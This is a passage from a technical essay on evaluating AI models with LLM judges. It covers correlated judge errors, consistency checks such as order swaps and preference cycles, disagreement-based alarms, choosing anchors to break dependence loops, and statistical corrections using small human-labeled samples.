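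*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the votes did not show which model was right.

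A team could try to model the correlation, but the verdicts alone don't reveal how much of the agreement comes from shared errors. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that if judges' errors can depend on one another in any way, the share of items that are truly good could be anything from 0 to 100%, whatever the votes. This is because the judges might all be responding to something unrelated to quality, such as length, and the same votes would then be possible with any number of good items.

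Assuming that good items get at least as many passes as bad ones does not narrow the range, because the assumption still allows both to get equally many, in which case the votes are uninformative.

Outside evidence narrows the range of possible values for the share of good outputs. Suppose human labels show that a judge passes at least 90% of good programs and fails at least 80% of bad ones. If it passes 70% of a new batch, and those limits still apply, then between 62.5% and 77.8% of the batch is good. This calculation by Chen and colleagues does not depend on any assumption about independence.

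Recording which judge cast each vote also helps, because two passes from reliable judges are stronger evidence than two from unreliable ones. In a test on labeling toxic comments with three models, Chen and colleagues roughly halved the width of the possible range by tracking which model cast each vote and using what was known about each model's accuracy.

### More agreement without the answer key

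Judges can agree more when they have less information. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had six judges grade how well models chose software tools, filled in their settings and put them in order. Judges gave 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four criteria, sometimes after seeing the correct sequence of tool calls and sometimes not. A program supplied the correct grades.

Two judges gave the same grade 79.1% of the time on average with the answer key and 92.6% of the time without it. Chance-corrected agreement also rose without the key, from 0.42 to 0.56. But on the hardest tasks, the judges' average agreement with the correct grades fell from about 81% to 79%.

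Verma and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to the prompt. Judges without an answer key were instructed to give full marks by default, so their grades clustered at the top. When the default was half marks, the judges' accuracy on hard tasks rose by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest models under test, and by at most one point for the other three. A default of full marks is most harmful when much of the work is bad.

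The answer key did not help every judge. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the correct grades slightly less well with it than without it. Verma and colleagues suggest that these two judges followed the key too closely and marked down acceptable alternatives. A follow-up test makes this less certain, because Gemini matched the correct grades at least as well with the key to an unrelated task as with the right key. That would be surprising if Gemini had been copying from the key, and it suggests that seeing any key made Gemini stricter.

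### Agreement on something people don't value

Judges can also agree because they share a view of quality that people don't hold. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with three people on 1,182 answers to questions about health, money and everyday life in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlations between two judges' scores, between a judge's and a person's, and between two people's.

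| What they scored | Two judges | A judge and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Whether the answer made things up | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Whether the answer met the task's requirements | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

In the first row, judges agree with each other exactly as much as people do. If both groups were responding to the same quality, a judge and a person should also correlate at about 0.36. The actual correlation is 0.21, so the judges must share something that people do not. Most of the gap closes in the third row, the only one with a checkable standard.

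Averaging several judges brought the results closer to people's on every measure, but Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that on the first two, even an unlimited number of similar judges would not match one person. The estimate extrapolates from only five judges, and the remaining gap for made-up content is very small. Even a small gap is notable, though, because the comparison is between a whole panel and a single person.

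### When does a panel get the right answer?

Several panels have recovered true rankings, at least roughly, without an answer key, including *EigenBench*'s panel on GPQA and the twelve models that Margalit and colleagues tested on TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, peer scores were a much better guide to accuracy than the models' scores for their own answers, whose correlation with accuracy was only 0.54. Margalit and colleagues caution that the judges may have seen these well-known questions in training, and that success on them doesn't validate grades for open-ended tasks.

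These results are compatible with Kohli's because ranking models is easier than settling individual verdicts. Suppose nine judges share a blind spot that makes them all wrongly fail the same 5% of every model's good answers. Voting can't correct those verdicts, but every model loses the same proportion of its good answers, so the ranking stays the same. An accurate ranking depends on whether errors affect all models alike, and the judges don't need to be independent.

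It also helps if the models differ a lot. Small differences in how a judge treats two models can reverse their ranking when they are close in quality, but not when they are far apart. This may be why *EigenBench* did so much worse among the strongest models, and why the rankings on MT-Bench were more robust than those on Omni-MATH. A team choosing between two leading models is in the hardest position, and can learn little about that choice from a high correlation across a wide range of models.

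For individual answers, a panel works best when its members make different errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) analyzes voting among several language models that answer the same question. If their errors are largely unrelated, the wrong votes are spread across many options and the correct answer gets the most votes. If many models choose the same wrong answer, as in the questions on Colombian law, that answer can win instead. Voting is less reliable for pass-or-fail verdicts than for problems with many possible answers, because all the judges that are wrong must give the same verdict.

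*LLMs as a Jury* also finds that answers from several different models are right more often, while repeated answers from one model can show more clearly which questions it is likely to get right. Strong agreement within one model is therefore useful for deciding which answers to check, even if it does little to improve them.

A team cannot tell from its judges' votes alone whether a new task meets these conditions. It needs some correct answers to find out whether the judges share errors and whether those errors affect every model alike. It may not need many, since Kohli's estimate of effective votes became stable at about 200 labeled items. Disagreement is easier to interpret without correct answers, because if two judges give opposite verdicts on the same program, at least one of them is wrong.

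## What can consistency checks detect, and what do they miss?

Conflicts within one judge's verdicts are informative for the same reason. Consistency checks look for them by asking a judge the same question in different ways. Suppose a judge prefers answer A to answer B, then prefers B when their order is swapped. If one answer is better, one of those verdicts is wrong, even if the team doesn't know which. These checks need no anchor, so a team can run them even on judges in a closed loop.

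### Asking the same question in different ways

The most common check swaps the order of two answers. A judge that changes its choice was relying on position or could not tell the answers apart. The share of changed choices also puts bounds on the judge's accuracy. If its choice changes in 40% of pairs, it is right once and wrong once in each of those pairs. Its accuracy over both orders is therefore between 20%, if all its other verdicts are wrong, and 80%, if they are all right.

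A team should count the choices that change after the swap. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), a study of long answers to questions, instead reports how much the swap changed each judge's accuracy, which was at most 2 points. That figure can be small even when many choices change, because the choices that become right offset those that become wrong.

Asking a judge exactly the same question again is a weaker check because it detects only random variation. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges gave the same verdict on repeated trials 86% of the time, but averaging over the repeats did not remove their preference for whichever answer came first.

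A team can also negate the question by asking which answer is worse. A judge that overlooks the change will name the same answer both times. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, ran this check, the order swap and a test for preference cycles on ten language models. When Mistral 7B compared summaries for coherence, its preferences contained no cycle in 95% of sets of five summaries. But it chose the same summary after the order swap in only 60% of pairs, and it answered the negated question consistently in only 51%. Guessing would score 50% on each of the last two checks.

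A strong preference for the first answer does not necessarily cause cycles, which may help explain Mistral's results. If a judge always picks the first answer and sees the pairs A-B, B-C and A-C, it picks A, B and A, which gives the consistent ranking A, B, C. If the last pair appears as C-A, the judge picks C instead, which creates a cycle. A test for cycles is therefore hard to interpret unless the judge sees each pair in both orders.

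Failing the negation check does not show which of the two verdicts is wrong. Llama 3 8B had the lowest negation score on the summaries, 49%, yet it agreed with people on 68% of pairs, more than six of the other nine models did. It may have judged the summaries reasonably well and misread the negated question. *FramingQA* (2026), a test of question answering, also varies whether a question presupposes a right or a wrong answer. A team could do the same with a judge by asking why A is better than B and then why B is better than A.

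Another check has the judge score two answers separately and then choose between them. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that the scores and the choice conflicted in 23% to 37% of about 10,800 pairs, depending on the judge (28% for GPT-4o). These conflicts include cases where a judge gave two answers the same score and then preferred one, which can be harmless, since two answers of slightly different quality may both deserve 4 out of 5. When they used a 100-point scale and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, the conflicts fell to between 15% and 29%.

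### Three consistent judges and a cyclic majority

A group of judges can produce a preference cycle even if each of them is consistent. The three rankings that tied under the Kemeny–Young method are an example:

- Judge 1 puts A over B over C.
- Judge 2 puts B over C over A.
- Judge 3 puts C over A over B.

If judges 1 and 3 prefer A to B, judges 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and judges 2 and 3 prefer C to A, the majority's preferences form a cycle. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) trace the study of such cycles to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785.

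If the answers have a true order, at least four of the nine preferences in these rankings are wrong, and at least one of the majority's three preferences is wrong too. If the order is a matter of taste, it's possible that no judge made a mistake, because the cycle comes from combining the rankings. A single judge can produce a cycle in the same way if it picks whichever answer is better on two of three criteria, such as accuracy, clarity and brevity. Its choices form a cycle if those criteria rank the answers as the three judges did.

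None of this involves a dependence cycle, because no ranking depends on the majority or on another ranking. Tarjan's algorithm can help find either kind of cycle, but it needs a different graph for each. In the graph for preference cycles, each answer is a node and each preference is an arrow. A preference cycle makes the order of the answers unclear even if every vote has outside support, while a dependence cycle can leave a clear ranking without outside support.

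### How often do judges produce cycles?

The measured rates come from quite different tests. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI judges, both now long outdated, compare three models' answers to each AlpacaEval instruction. They presented every pair in both orders. Jahan and colleagues tested three judges on answers that people had also compared. Gupta and Kumar had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 articles.

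| Study | What one test covers | Judge | Share with a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | three answers | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | three answers | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |
| *TrustJudge* | four answers | GPT-4o | 11.7% |
| *TrustJudge* | five answers | GPT-4o | 24.3% |
| Jahan and colleagues | three answers | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Jahan and colleagues | three answers | Llama 4 Scout | 12.2% |
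| Jahan and colleagues | three answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% |
| Gupta and Kumar | three summaries | four judges | 0.8–4.1% |

These judges are all older than the leading models of late 2026, so current rates may be lower. The rows are also hard to compare because set sizes and counting rules differ. A set of four answers contains four groups of three, and a set of five contains ten. If 3% of these groups failed independently, 11% of sets of four and 26% of sets of five would contain a failure, which is close to GPT-4o's figures in *TrustJudge*. *TrustJudge* also counts a failure when A ties with B and B ties with C but A does not tie with C, and most of its failures involve ties. Jahan and colleagues treat a group as untestable when one answer beats both others, which probably makes their rates higher than if they had counted all groups.

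A judge that chose at random between each pair of answers would produce cycles in 25% of groups of three. GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better, and the order of the answers changed at least one of its choices on over 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when the three models it compared were about equally good. Answer order explained some of these cycles, but others remained on instructions where order didn't change any choices. Xu and colleagues suggest that a judge's underlying criteria can produce circular preferences, as in rock-paper-scissors, when answers are close in quality.

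A judge with a low overall rate of cycles can still be inconsistent on particular items. Gupta and Kumar found cycles in at most 4.1% of groups of three summaries, but between 33% and 67% of articles had at least one, depending on the judge and criterion. This is partly because each article's eight summaries form 56 such groups. When Llama 3.1 70B judged coherence, its rate of 0.8% amounted to about one cycle for every two articles. Mistral Small's cycles were more concentrated, with 17 of the 56 groups cyclic on its worst article. Random choices would produce 14 on average, and the maximum possible is 20.

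Averages over many instructions can also appear more consistent than they are. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the average win rates of 20 models. But when they ranked the models by win rate against a single opponent, only 20% of the models kept the same rank across all opponents.

### What the repairs discard

One repair is a round-robin, in which every model faces every other. A Bradley–Terry fit then gives each model a strength, s, and assumes that model i beats model j with this probability:

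s_i / (s_i + s_j)

The fit finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely. Since each model gets a single number, the ranking can't contain a cycle. In the example with three judges, each answer wins three of its six comparisons, so all three answers get the same strength. The cycle becomes a tie, and the ranking no longer shows that A beat B by two votes to one.

(Like the scores in *EigenBench*, the strengths depend on one another, but apart from the choice of scale there is exactly one solution as long as a chain of wins leads from every model to every other.)

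For the 20 models, this method produced a ranking slightly closer to Chatbot Arena's human ranking than AlpacaEval's usual comparison with one fixed opponent did. Kendall's tau rose from 0.82 to 0.86, so about 13 of the 190 model pairs were ordered differently from the human ranking, down from about 17. To avoid running all 190 pairings of a full round-robin, Xu and colleagues also propose matching each new model with opponents of similar strength, which takes about five pairings for a list of this size.

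Another repair removes the fewest preferences needed to eliminate all cycles. In the example with three judges, removing any one of the majority's preferences is enough. Each won by two votes to one, so the choice is arbitrary. If the true order is A, B, C, the wrong preference is C over A, but the votes don't identify it. If the true order is A, C, B, two of the three preferences are wrong, so removing one cannot recover the order.

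Gupta and Kumar compared this repair with counting wins, checking both against human rankings of the eight systems that wrote the summaries. With Llama as the judge, the repair agreed with the human ranking on one more of the 28 pairs of systems than counting wins did. With GPT-4o mini it agreed on one fewer, and with the other two judges the number was the same.

In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) discard more data when cleaning training sets for judges. They use Tarjan's algorithm to find groups of answers linked by conflicting preferences, rank the answers in each group by number of wins, and drop the comparisons that contradict the ranking. This removed about 20% of the data. When models trained on the full data compared answers, 64.3% of the answers ended up in such groups, against 50.5% for models trained on the cleaned data. Agreement with people changed much less, rising from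 66.5% to 67.1%.

Recording a tie when a judge's choice changes with the order of the answers, as Awuni and colleagues did, discards information about how strongly the judge preferred each answer. Suppose a judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and a 45% chance when B comes first. The two choices conflict, but the average of 67.5% still favors A. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that combining the probabilities before choosing a winner raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%. Choosing a winner separately in each order had produced many ties, which earned only half credit.

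*TrustJudge* combines the two orders in a similar way. GPT-4o's rate of conflicts in sets of five answers fell from 24.3% to 6.0%, and its accuracy rose from 78.7% to 81.5%. The accuracy measure counts every tie as wrong, so part of the accuracy gain may come from fewer ties.

### Alarms that need no answer key

Self-consistent judges may still contradict one another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, different judges agreed on only 76% of verdicts, and *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found substantial disagreement among judges that were reasonably self-consistent.

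Corrada-Emmanuel uses such disagreements to build "no-knowledge alarms." Suppose two judges each grade 100 programs as pass or fail and disagree on 30. Exactly one judge is wrong in each disagreement, so they made at least 30 errors between them. One of them must have made at least 15, and is therefore at most 85% accurate. If a team requires 90% accuracy from both judges, the alarm goes off. There can be no false alarms as long as every program has a correct verdict, but the alarm cannot identify the judge at fault.

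With more than two verdicts, the method considers every possible answer key, and the alarm goes off if no key would let all the judges meet the requirement. Corrada-Emmanuel illustrates this with 25 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. GPT-4 and a panel of researchers had each marked the first answer as better, the second as better, or the two as tied. Votes by other human experts provided an answer key, which the alarm does not use. The next table shows how often each grader matched that key.

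| Grader | First answer better (4 pairs) | Second answer better (14 pairs) | Tie (7 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25% | 64% | 57% |
| Researchers | 50% | 86% | 14% |

(These figures follow the paper's tables. Its text swaps the two graders.)

According to Corrada-Emmanuel, the alarm goes off when both graders are required to be at least 50% accurate on each of the three kinds of pair. The published counts contradict this. If the researchers' own marks were the correct answers, the researchers would be 100% accurate, and GPT-4 would be right on 3 of the 4 pairs where the first answer was better, 10 of the 18 where the second was better, and all 3 ties. Both graders would meet the requirement, so the alarm should not go off.

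The alarm would go off at 70%, though. The researchers chose the first answer four times and a tie three times. If they were right on at least 70% of the pairs where the first answer was better and at least 70% of the ties, the answer key could contain at most five such pairs and four ties. The second answer would then be better in at least 16 of the 25 pairs. GPT-4 chose the second answer only ten times, so it could be right on at most 62.5% of those.

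A consistency check can correctly detect errors but greatly understate how many there are. GPT-4 and the researchers disagreed on 9 of the 25 pairs, which proves only that at least one of them was at most 80% accurate. Measured against the expert votes, GPT-4 was 56% accurate and the researchers were 60% accurate.

The calculation at 70% used only how often each judge chose each option. Two judges could choose each option the same number of times and still disagree on every pair. Comparing their choices item by item would reveal this. A proposed answer key can also be treated as another judge in the comparison, but if the alarm then goes off, the error may be in the key.

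### Why agreement proves nothing

In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) explains that two judges who disagree can't both be perfect, but complete agreement is consistent with any level of accuracy. In the example with 100 programs, the judges might be right on all 70 programs where they agree, or wrong on all 70, so their average accuracy could be anywhere from 15% to 85%. If they had agreed on all 100, it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

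*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) likewise notes that judges that behave alike will not set off its alarm, whether they are right or wrong. This is a practical problem because judges often make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language models matched another judge's wrong answer in 73 of the 84 cases where that judge was confidently wrong.

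A single judge can also pass every check while being wrong every time. Suppose a judge gives each answer a fixed score and always prefers the answer with the higher score. Whatever the score measures, its choices will stay the same when the answers swap places, reverse correctly when the question is negated, match its scores and never form a cycle. A judge that scores answers by length will consistently prefer longer ones, and a judge that gives better answers lower scores will always choose the worse one.

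Real judges have steady preferences of this kind. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tests judges that handle images as well as text, found them even more vulnerable to longer answers than to the order of answers. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), GPT-4o chose the first answer 18 percentage points more often when it was labeled "expert" and the other "unknown" than when the labels were reversed. Swapping the order of the answers won't reveal this bias if each label moves with its answer. The judges' written explanations rarely mentioned the labels. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both models and people.

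A team can change only an answer's label, length or formatting and see whether the judge's verdict changes. This detects bias without an answer key, but it finds only the biases that someone thinks to test.

### Does consistency predict accuracy in practice?

Judges that get everything backwards are rare, so a consistent judge may usually be an accurate one. The best evidence for this comes from the order swap. Liu and colleagues reworded each model's prompt ten times and found that wordings with higher order consistency generally produced more agreement with people. Across the ten models, order consistency on the original prompts also correlated with human agreement, at 0.88 for summaries and 0.91 for the relevance of search results, but only 0.40 for putting events in order.

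Some of this correlation follows from arithmetic. Suppose a judge is right on 75% of the pairs where its choice stays the same when the answers are swapped. On every other pair, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracy there is 50%. If its order consistency rises from 60% to 90%, its overall accuracy rises from 65% to 72.5%. At 100% consistency, accuracy reaches 75%, and any further gain has to come from correcting errors the judge makes in both orders, which the swap cannot detect.

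Other checks predict accuracy less well. On the summaries, the correlation with agreement with people was 0.53 for the cycle test and 0.16 for the negation check. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average share of five-summary sets without a cycle from 91% to 64%, but their average agreement with people stayed between 65% and 66%.

Jahan and colleagues also found little connection between cycles and accuracy. Gemini produced cycles about three times as often as GPT-4o but was nearly as accurate (68.3% compared with 69.4%). In 248 of the 419 cases where GPT-4o disagreed with people, it chose the longer answer, a slightly stronger lean towards length than either of the other judges showed. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 8B gave identical scores on repeated trials more often than Qwen 2.5 7B (97.3% of the time compared with 92.3%), but its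 scores matched human ratings less well. On mathematics, its correlation with human ratings was 0.03, compared with 0.51 for Qwen.

Gupta and Kumar compared the test for cycles with prediction sets, which use human scores. They measured how far each judge's scores, from 1 to 5, were from human scores on half of the summaries, then found a distance large enough to cover 90% of those differences. If the distance is 1, a new summary that the judge scores 4 gets the set 3 to 5. Over many similar summaries, at least 90% of such sets should contain the human score. If a set covers the whole scale, the judge's score is almost no help in predicting the human one.

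They conclude that cycles and wide sets identify the same unreliable criteria. This holds for fluency, which had some of the highest rates of cycles and nearly the widest possible sets, but not for GPT-4o mini's verdicts on whether a summary was factually consistent with its article. Factual consistency had the fewest cycles of the four criteria, so it would seem the most reliable judged by cycles alone, yet its sets contained 4.8 of the five possible scores on average. Relevance had more cycles but much narrower sets, averaging 3.2 scores.

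The width of a set is also more useful for identifying which criteria a judge scores less accurately than for identifying which individual summaries it scores less accurately. The correlation between width and the judge's error was 0.58 across all judges and criteria, but ranged from −0.01 to 0.34 within single criteria.

Consistency is least informative when a judge repeatedly makes the same mistake. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes earlier work in which consistency-based error detection did worse than chance on wrong answers that a model kept repeating. It also describes a test with 160 business and finance questions, in which judges without a reference answer agreed with experts mainly on questions the judges could answer correctly themselves. If a judge has a stable false belief about a question, it can give the same wrong verdict even when a team reorders the answers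 or rewords the question.

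## How much outside evidence does a loop need?

Only evidence from outside the loop can expose a mistake that a judge makes every time. How much a team needs depends on what it wants from the loop. One anchor in each loop is enough to compute pass-or-fail verdicts. Computing mutual scores requires a set of trusted outside scores and a decision about how much those should count. Estimating the true quality of a model's work requires human labels, often hundreds. A judge no better than the model it grades can reduce that number by at most about half.

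### One anchor in every loop

In the example with six verdicts, b depends on c, c on d, and d on b. If a person checks b, the pipeline can compute d from b and then c from d.

The same approach works in any network if every loop contains at least one anchor. The verdicts without anchors then form no loops among themselves, so at least one of them depends only on known values. The pipeline computes that one, then another whose inputs are now known, and so on until none are left.

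The choice of anchor matters when loops overlap. The three-report network has a long loop through A, B and C and a short one between B and C. Anchoring B or C covers both loops, but anchoring A covers only the long one. If a check finds A's report unsound, C's report is sound exactly when B's is, and B's is sound exactly when C's is not, so no consistent values exist for B and C. If the check finds A's report sound, C's is unsound and B's is sound. Covering every loop guarantees a result whatever the checks find, while a team that covers fewer may still get one, depending on what the checks find.

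Mathematicians call the smallest set that covers every loop a minimum feedback vertex set. In a small graph, a program can find it by trying each verdict alone, then every pair, and so on. The program can treat each strongly connected component separately. The number of loops is a poor guide to the number of anchors, because one verdict may lie on thousands of loops. But if twelve models' scores each depend on all the others, the team has to anchor eleven, since any two unanchored scores would still form a loop.

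### How many words must a reader already know?

Dictionaries show this on a large scale. A reader can learn a word from its definition only if they know the words in the definition, and some chains of definitions lead back to where they started. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014) asked how few words a reader must already know to learn all the rest from the dictionary. The answer is the size of the minimum feedback vertex set.

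They first repeatedly removed every word that no remaining definition used, until there were none left to remove. The remaining words, about a tenth of the dictionary, form the kernel. The next step is much harder because the general problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. They used an optimization program that requires at least one word from each loop and adds loops to its list only as needed.

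| Dictionary | Words | Kernel | Smallest set found | Share of all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 | 1.5% |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 | 1.5% |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 | 1.3% |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 | 1.5% |

The first two results are exact. The other two are only close to the minimum, even after several days of computing. *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions* (2025) describes the amount of computation required as a major obstacle. The study also simplified the dictionaries by ignoring grammar and keeping only each word's first meaning.

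Each dictionary has a huge number of smallest sets. If a pipeline has a similar structure, the team can choose the set whose verdicts are easiest for people to check.

However, the chains can be long. Some words in Merriam-Webster are 14 steps from the kernel. If a pipeline had a chain that long, each step was right 95% of the time, and every error carried through, the last verdict would be right only about half the time. A minimum set of anchors is enough to compute every verdict, but checking whether those verdicts are right requires additional anchors.

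### Mixing trusted scores into a ranking

Anchoring eleven scores out of twelve would leave little for peer grading to do. The usual alternative is to give the outside evidence a fixed share in every score:

t = (1 − s)tT + sp

As before, T is the trust matrix and t is the list of scores. The new list p contains trusted outside scores that add up to 1, and s is their weight, from 0 to 1. *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* describes the same idea as a random walk. In a walk among judges, the current judge usually picks the next one, but with probability s the next judge is drawn at random according to p.

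Suppose again that A gives itself 0.9 and B 0.1, while B gives each model 0.5. Without outside scores, A gets 0.83. If p is 0.5 for each model and s is 0.5, A's score falls to 0.625. The next table also shows what happens if the outside scores favor A.

| Weight of the outside scores, s | A's score if p gives A 0.5 | A's score if p gives A 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
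| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The trust matrix alone could not show whether A overrates itself or B underrates A. The outside scores determine which conclusion is drawn, so a team that sets them all equal to be neutral is still claiming that the models are equally good.

Any s above zero also guarantees exactly one solution. If each of two models gives credit only to itself, the scores equal p, even when s is 0.01. The formula also limits cliques. If A gives itself all its credit and B gives A 0.1, A ends up with the entire score when there are no outside scores. When s is 0.2 and all of p's weight is on B, A gets 0.29. EigenTrust was meant to work this way. Prost explains that its pre-trusted peers serve to break up groups of malicious ones. Chang and colleagues use the version without pre-trusted peers.

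Choosing p means deciding whom to trust before the calculation begins. *Trust beyond reputation* (2011) calls this EigenTrust's main drawback, because the trusted peers become targets for attack and nothing ensures that they stay trustworthy. Trusting every entrant equally isn't safe either, because a developer with one entry in a field of ten could raise its share of p from 10% to 31% by entering three more versions of the same model. Prost cites a proof that no reputation rule that treats all identities alike can resist fake ones, though some rules that treat them differently can.

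The choice of s also depends on how reliable the outside scores are. It should be high if they are more reliable than the judges, but nothing inside the network can show whether they are. Even a good p only reduces the effect of the judges' bias. If A and B are equally good, A's score of 0.625 is still too high, and removing the remaining bias requires measuring it.

### Correcting a judge with a small labeled sample

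The simplest way to measure a judge's bias is to have people grade some of the same answers. Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers from a model. People then grade a random 200 of them and pass 71%, while the judge passes 82% of those 200. The judge's pass rate is 11 points too high on the sample, and subtracting those 11 points from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 69% for all the answers.

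This method is called prediction-powered inference. A refined version gives the judge's verdicts a weight estimated from the data, so a useless judge has almost no effect on the result. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) notes that with very few labels, this version can still do worse than ignoring the judge. The software it describes does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 labels.

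Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many labels such corrections can save. The answer depends on r, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Even with unlimited free verdicts from the judge, each human label can do the work of at most this many:

1 / (1 − r²)

They then proved that r² is at most one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it grades. In that case, using the judge reduces the number of labels needed by at most half. This limit applies to every unbiased method that draws its sample at random and treats the judge as a black box.

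For example, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge's verdicts on those answers are also 90% accurate. The judge then makes 100 errors, as many as the model. At best, it rejects all 100 wrong answers but also 100 right ones, so half its rejections are mistaken. In that case, 200 human labels used with the judge are as informative as 360 without it. If the judge rejects only 50 of the wrong answers and 50 right ones, the 200 labels are as informative as about 250.

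Actual savings were mostly smaller. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and on MT-Bench, the factor stayed below two except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge report probabilities raised the factor a little, bringing it just above two for one more model.

High agreement with people does not get around the limit, or even guarantee a correct ranking without labels. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, model A gets those and 5 more right, and model B gets those and 10 more right. The judge is wrong on the other 20 questions, so a model agrees with it there only when the model is also wrong. The judge therefore gives A 95 and B 90, though their true scores are 85 and 90. More generally, Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with the truth 95% of the time can be biased by 5 points in either direction, so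 models less than 10 points apart may come out in the wrong order.

The limit does not apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes only a quarter as many errors as the model, the bound rises from two to eight. Grading against a reference answer can have this effect, as can using a strong model to grade a weak one. Comparing the newest models with each other is where a judge helps least, and it is also where teams most want help. (The proof applies to any imperfect grader, including poorly instructed crowdworkers.)

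### Can labels for one model help grade another?

Dorner and colleagues assume that people label some of the new model's own answers. A team could avoid far more labeling if its existing labels for older models were enough. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tried this at the National University of Singapore in *Beyond Consensus*. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and each model judged all the feedback. People had labeled the feedback from six of the models.

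Most of the judges were far too agreeable. They typically passed over 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones, and all fourteen judges missed 26% of the invalid comments. Jain and colleagues modeled the share of a model's comments that a judge passes as:

g × v + (1 − g) × (1 − w)

Here g is the share of the model's comments that are valid, v is the share of valid comments that the judge passes, and w is the share of invalid comments that it rejects. When fourteen models each write and judge comments, there are 42 unknowns and 196 observed pass rates. Even with more pass rates than unknowns, the estimates of g were off by as much as 15.8 percentage points without human labels. One labeled dataset reduced the error to that of the best voting rule, which rejects a comment if at least four judges object. Five labeled datasets reduced it to 1.2 points.

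That last number is less impressive than it sounds. Calibration used five of the six labeled models, which left only one model in each test, so the "maximum" error was that model's error, averaged over six tests. Five of the six models also had nearly the same quality, between 92.8% and 95.4% valid. Predicting each model's quality from the average of the other five, without any judges, would have been off by 2.3 points on average, so the judges roughly halved an error that was already small.

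The five datasets also required a lot of labeling. They contain about 5,000 comments, and labeling five of the six sets took an estimated 200 hours. At the same pace, labeling 400 random comments from the new model would take perhaps 16 hours and give an estimate with a standard error of about 1.3 points. The Singapore method needs no new labels for the next model, so it is worthwhile only for a team that evaluates many models.

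It also works only if each judge's error rates stay the same from one model to the next. The judge in the earlier example passes 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. A standard correction, named after Rogan and Gladen, subtracts the 30% from a model's pass rate and divides by the 50-point gap between the two rates. For a model with a 60% pass rate, this correctly gives 60% good answers. But the persuasive model in that example had a 70% pass rate with only half its answers good, because the judge passed more of its bad ones. For that model the correction gives 80%, which is further from the true 50% than the uncorrected 70%.

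Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a real case in which a judge reversed the order of two models. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded any lead for Gemma. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model restored the right order but overstated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points.

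The warning sign was the gap between the judge's pass rates for right and wrong answers, which was 38 points for Qwen and only 9 for Gemma. The correction divides by this gap, so a small gap magnifies every error. Fiedler recommends measuring the gap for each model before sharing labels between them, though this reduces how many labels sharing saves. The check can also miss a problem. In mathematics, the difference between the two gaps could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were practically tied.

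Other corrections fail in other circumstances. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested a correction that learns how likely an answer is to be right given the judge's score. When 30% of the labeled answers were right but 51% of the test answers were, the correction's estimates were 14 points too low. The Rogan–Gladen correction was almost unaffected, because it relies on the judge's error rates, not on how common right answers are.

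### Checking what the judges agree on

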